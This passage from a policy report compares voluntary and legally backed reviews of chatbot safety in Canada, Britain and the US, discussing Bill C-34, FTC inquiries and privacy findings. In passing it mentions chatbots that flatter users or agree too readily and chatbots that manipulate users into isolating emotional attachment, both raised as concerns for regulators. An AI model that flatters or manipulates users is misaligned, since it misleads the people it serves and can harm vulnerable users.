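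In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, Dufresne (2026) promised to keep monitoring OpenAI and called for more modern privacy laws.

### How the two Canadian reviews compare

| | Privacy regulators | Canadian institute |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Three years | Almost eight months after Solomon announced the work, no public report |
| Scope | Personal information in two early models | OpenAI's safety procedures, as Solomon described them |
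| Access | Written submissions, staff interviews and internal test results | Negotiated with OpenAI, on terms that are not public |
| Published reasons | The evidence, OpenAI's objections and each regulator's reasoning | None known |
| Remedy | Commitments with deadlines, quarterly reports and possible provincial orders | OpenAI's promises to ministers, mostly without public deadlines |

The voluntary approach was much faster at getting promises. OpenAI wrote to ministers two days after they met, while the privacy regulators took three years to publish their report. OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 almost two years before the report came out and GPT-4 about a year before. The investigators had not tested any of the newer models, so families would have learned little from the report about what ChatGPT might tell a teenager at that time.

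But people can check the regulators' work in a way they can't check the institute's review. A reader who thinks the regulators were too lenient can compare each recommendation with what OpenAI agreed to do.

Legal powers may not have caused all the differences. The regulators had to apply four laws to a new technology, which slowed the investigation, and they already had a practice of publishing their findings. The institute could publish its reasons without new powers if its agreement with OpenAI allowed it, but the power to compel evidence is harder to replace.

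Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, moved faster by asking a narrower question. In June 2023 it began investigating whether Snap had properly assessed the privacy risks of My AI, a chatbot in Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers. That October it warned that it might stop Snap from offering the chatbot in Britain until the company produced an adequate assessment. Snap completed a more thorough assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without imposing a penalty.

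The My AI case took less than a year and got a specific fault fixed while the product was still in use. A voluntary reviewer could have asked for the same assessment but could not have threatened to suspend the chatbot. But the British investigation was about data protection, so it did not establish how well My AI responded to a teenager in distress.

### The American inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has asked about harms that a privacy regulator can't easily address. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their companion chatbots on children and teenagers. SiliconANGLE's *FTC questions OpenAI, Meta and others over child protections in AI companions* (2025) lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

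The FTC asked the companies how they evaluated safety, limited children's use, and warned users and parents about risks. It also asked for detailed information on product features, usage, and internal governance of the chatbots, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). That information could help show whether a company makes its chatbot harder to leave, which an outside tester would struggle to establish.

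The companies had to answer, but the FTC was using a power meant for studies, so it cannot use the inquiry itself to order a company to change anything. Lennett noted in *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* that the agency gave no timeline. DLA Piper warned that such studies often take years to produce a public report. The chatbots may be very different by then.

A second investigation could lead to a lawsuit. In October 2026 the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi first reported (*Scoop*, 2026). Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi's source (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*,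 2026).

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The FTC had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law when the subpoenas became known, and an investigation can end without a case. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the White House task force that agreed with the companies on deadlines for their voluntary commitments. This dual role could make the companies take those deadlines more seriously, but it could also lead people to suspect that politics will affect who gets sued.

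### When a broken promise becomes illegal

No American law requires companies to sign voluntary commitments, but federal law prohibits them from deceiving consumers. To establish deception under a policy it adopted in 1983, the FTC must show that a company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead people who interpreted it reasonably. It must also show that the claim, omission or act was material, meaning that it was likely to affect people's decisions, such as whether to use the product.

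Suppose a chatbot company advertises that it alerts parents when a teenager shows signs of suicidal distress, but switched the alerts off six months ago. A parent could reasonably believe the advertisement and choose the product because of it. The FTC would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a child came to harm.

The case would be much harder if the company had said only that parents "may" receive an alert. An alert system that missed half the serious cases might still fit that description. The FTC would need evidence, perhaps from a survey or the rest of the advertisement, that parents reasonably expected something better. A promise to "keep improving safety" would be even harder to enforce, because almost any change could count as an improvement.

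The FTC would also need to connect the promise to consumers. OpenAI addressed its February 2026 letter to Canadian ministers, whom American law would not normally protect, rather than to people choosing a chatbot. The FTC could more easily use a similar claim on a page for American customers. A broken promise is not necessarily deceptive, because the company might have meant it sincerely and later changed its mind. But if the company kept advertising a safeguard after removing it, the advertisement would be false.

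The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order that makes later violations expensive. In 2011 it accused Facebook of misleading users about their privacy, and Facebook agreed to an order that the FTC made final in 2012. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken that order.

Deception law gives a company a reason to keep its specific public promises, but also gives its lawyers a reason to make those promises vague. Deception law can't help a user whose chatbot company promised nothing, though the FTC can also act against unfair practices. To win an unfairness case, it has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial harm, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the harm, and that the benefits don't outweigh it.

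California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue. They don't have to show that the operator broke a promise, but a lawsuit usually comes after someone has been harmed.

### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

On 10 June 2026, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and chatbots. The government argued that voluntary action had "not kept pace" with online harms (Government of Canada, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*).

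The text of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a chatbot partly by its ability to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, which a general product such as ChatGPT could probably do. Companies that run regulated chatbots would have to:

- take adequate measures against harmful content, including content that incites violence or encourages a child to self-harm
- reduce the risk that the chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional, encourages suicide or violence, or uses manipulation to build an emotional attachment that may isolate the user
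- interrupt a conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, and direct them to a crisis service where they can reach a person
- give users a way to report failures, and someone to contact with concerns

The bill would therefore cover what a chatbot says to people, which most of OpenAI's promises to Canada did not. But the duty to interrupt a conversation may need careful rules, because a distressed user who suddenly loses the conversation might feel rejected and might not call a helpline.

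The bill would require each company to submit a digital safety plan explaining its criteria for police referrals, if it has any, and listing the number of referrals and the agencies it notified. It would not set those criteria itself. This is close to what Owen and Hayes wanted, since they had warned against prioritizing police reports over safer design. Bélisle-Pipon had proposed going further and having Parliament set the referral threshold.

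The plans would fill only part of the gap in OpenAI's current figures. The bill does not specifically require a company to report how many worrying conversations its staff examined but did not refer. The government could add that requirement by regulation, or the Commission could demand the number. Companies would have to publish their plans but could leave out trade secrets and other confidential business information, so a company might argue that its exact referral criteria should stay secret.

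### How the Commission could enforce the law

The Commission could summon OpenAI's employees to give evidence under oath. Its inspectors could demand documents and enter an office with a warrant or the occupant's consent. If the law had been in force before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Commission could have asked afterwards why staff had not referred the first account and whether the software had flagged the second, without having to negotiate for the answers. Reaching records and staff in California could still have been difficult.

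The bill would also let employees who write to the Commission ask it to keep their identities confidential. An employee who disagreed with a company's decision not to call the police could then tell the Commission without relying on the company to invite a reviewer.

The Commission could order a company to comply and could register the order with the Federal Court, making it enforceable like the court's own orders. The maximum penalty for a violation would be C$10 million or 3% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. For a company with revenue of C$20 billion, that would be C$600 million. Each day a violation continued would count as a separate violation. Companies convicted of defying an order or misleading the Commission could face fines of up to 5% of revenue, but a company that had taken proper care to avoid the violation would have a defence.

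The Commission could also accredit research and education organisations and order a company to give them data listed in its safety plan. That list excludes users' conversations with the chatbot, which protects privacy but would stop researchers from rereading flagged chats this way.

### Critics of the bill

The most common complaint about the bill is that it leaves too much undecided. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticised the government for leaving dozens of important issues to future regulations. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* adds that nobody will know the law's precise scope until the government circulates draft rules. In paNOW's *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded an AI safety group, called the bill an important first step but said its effectiveness would depend on the details. Regulations would at least let the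 government update those details as chatbots change, without returning to Parliament each time.

Others want stronger protection. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, thinks Ottawa must do more about chatbots that flatter users and agree with them too readily, according to rdnewsnow's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026). The Canadian Bar Association's *The Safe Social Media Act falls short on kids’ online safety* calls for amendments to protect children's distinct rights.

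Civil liberties critics worry that the bill will make companies too cautious. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and large penalties will shape how chatbot companies act as intermediaries between users and the police. The bill doesn't require companies to refer users to the police, but a company afraid of blame might still refer more of them. The Commission could reduce this risk by checking for mistaken referrals as well as missed threats.

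Schuler says in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that the digital rights group OpenMedia wants the Commission to be more independent and wants safety plans to protect users' rights.

Much of the debate has been about another part of the bill, a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the ban could begin before the Commission was ready to approve the safety plans that would exempt platforms. The ban could also face a court challenge on free speech grounds. It would not apply to chatbot accounts, but a dispute over the ban could delay the bill's chatbot rules.

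The bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee on 5 December, with one day of public testimony left. The committee expects to consider amendments in the new year. The governing Liberals have a majority in the House, so the bill will probably pass there, but it also needs Senate approval. The government would then have to set up the Commission and write the regulations. Canadians may wait a long time for the first safety plan, and until then the government will depend on voluntary cooperation for most questions about violence and self-harm.

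### Do compulsory powers do better?

The best argument for compulsory powers is that a company can't end the review when it becomes uncomfortable. OpenAI disputed the privacy regulators' authority and findings, but the regulators finished the investigation and published their reasons. Under a voluntary arrangement, OpenAI could have stopped answering questions. The British MPs who examined AI safety in November wanted legal powers to obtain models for the same reason.

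The most serious objection to reviews backed by law is delay, since a three-year investigation is too slow for a fault that might harm someone immediately. The US centre's voluntary work with OpenAI led to a repair within one business day, because both sides wanted to fix the flaw. A regulator with legal powers could still ask for a quick repair before starting a formal case, and the My AI investigation suggests that a focused case can take months instead of years. Voluntary reviews can also be slow, as the Canadian institute's negotiations showed.

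A regulator's mandate can also be too narrow. The privacy regulators recognised that ChatGPT created foreseeable harms beyond privacy but said these were outside their mandate. A minister can ask a voluntary reviewer to look at suicide, violence and emotional dependence together, though the company may refuse. Bill C-34 would give one regulator authority over all three, so compulsory powers need not be this narrow.

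The threat of penalties can make a company defensive. Its lawyers may check every answer, and its engineers may hesitate to speculate about what went wrong. The UK institute was able to meet OpenAI's engineers every week and attack unfinished safeguards, which might have been difficult if each weakness risked a fine. But voluntary reviews don't avoid this problem when families are already suing the company.

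Legal powers are also of little use to a regulator that lacks experts. It may demand a filter's settings and receive thousands of pages that none of its staff can interpret. Canada's four privacy regulators worked together partly to share their expertise. The new Commission would need people who understand chatbots, mental health and police threat assessment, and it would have to compete with AI companies for some of them. A voluntary institute that already employs such people may find more faults than an inexperienced regulator with extensive legal powers.

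Another objection is that a country can't easily control a foreign company. OpenAI could contest a Canadian order or, in an extreme case, withdraw ChatGPT from Canada. But it would lose millions of users by leaving, and in the privacy case it made changes even though it challenged the regulators' authority. A small country has less influence, and the US government may oppose foreign rules on American technology. Voluntary reviews face the same difficulty. Britain, for example, lost access to new American models for 17 days.

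### Voluntary testing with a power to compel

Governments can combine voluntary and legally backed reviews. A voluntary institute could do the early technical work, and a regulator could step in if the company withheld evidence or left a serious fault unfixed. In the model of background threats, this would make the consequences of refusing to cooperate much more certain, because the company would face an existing law instead of a bill that might never pass.

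Bill C-34 would let the Commission back a voluntary review with legal powers. The Commission could make arrangements with federal departments, including the one that houses the Canadian institute. Suppose the institute asked OpenAI for a random sample of 200 flagged conversations, including dismissed ones, and gave it 30 days to agree on privacy protections. If OpenAI refused, the institute could tell the Commission, whose inspectors could demand the records. If the sample showed that OpenAI was breaking the law, the Commission could order changes and impose a penalty if the company ignored the order.

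Company engineers might stop speaking openly to the institute if it passed everything they said to the Commission. NASA's reporting programme for pilots deals with a similar problem by keeping most reports from the agency that can punish the pilots. The institute could agree to tell the Commission only when a company refuses a request or fails to fix a serious fault by a deadline. It should also have to report any immediate danger to life, even if it had promised confidentiality.

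The bill would also let a company turn a promise into a legal duty through an undertaking, a written agreement with the Commission about a particular failure. For example, OpenAI might agree to fix faulty crisis messages by a certain date and let an outside tester confirm the fix. If it signed the agreement before the Commission issued a notice of violation, it would avoid a penalty for that failure, but it could face a penalty or prosecution if it then broke the agreement.

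This would give a company a good reason to admit a fault early, but it could also let the company avoid a penalty by making a weak promise. The bill would allow the Commission to publish undertakings but would not require it to. Parliament could make publication compulsory, with exceptions for details that would help attackers or identify users. The public could then see what the company had promised to do and by when.

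Companies also have to believe that a regulator will use its legal powers. OSHA could remove dangerous workplaces from its voluntary safety programme but often left them in, which made the threat of removal much weaker. A chatbot regulator would have to demand records when a company refused to share them and penalise any company that kept breaking its undertakings, though it would not need to fine every company that made a mistake.
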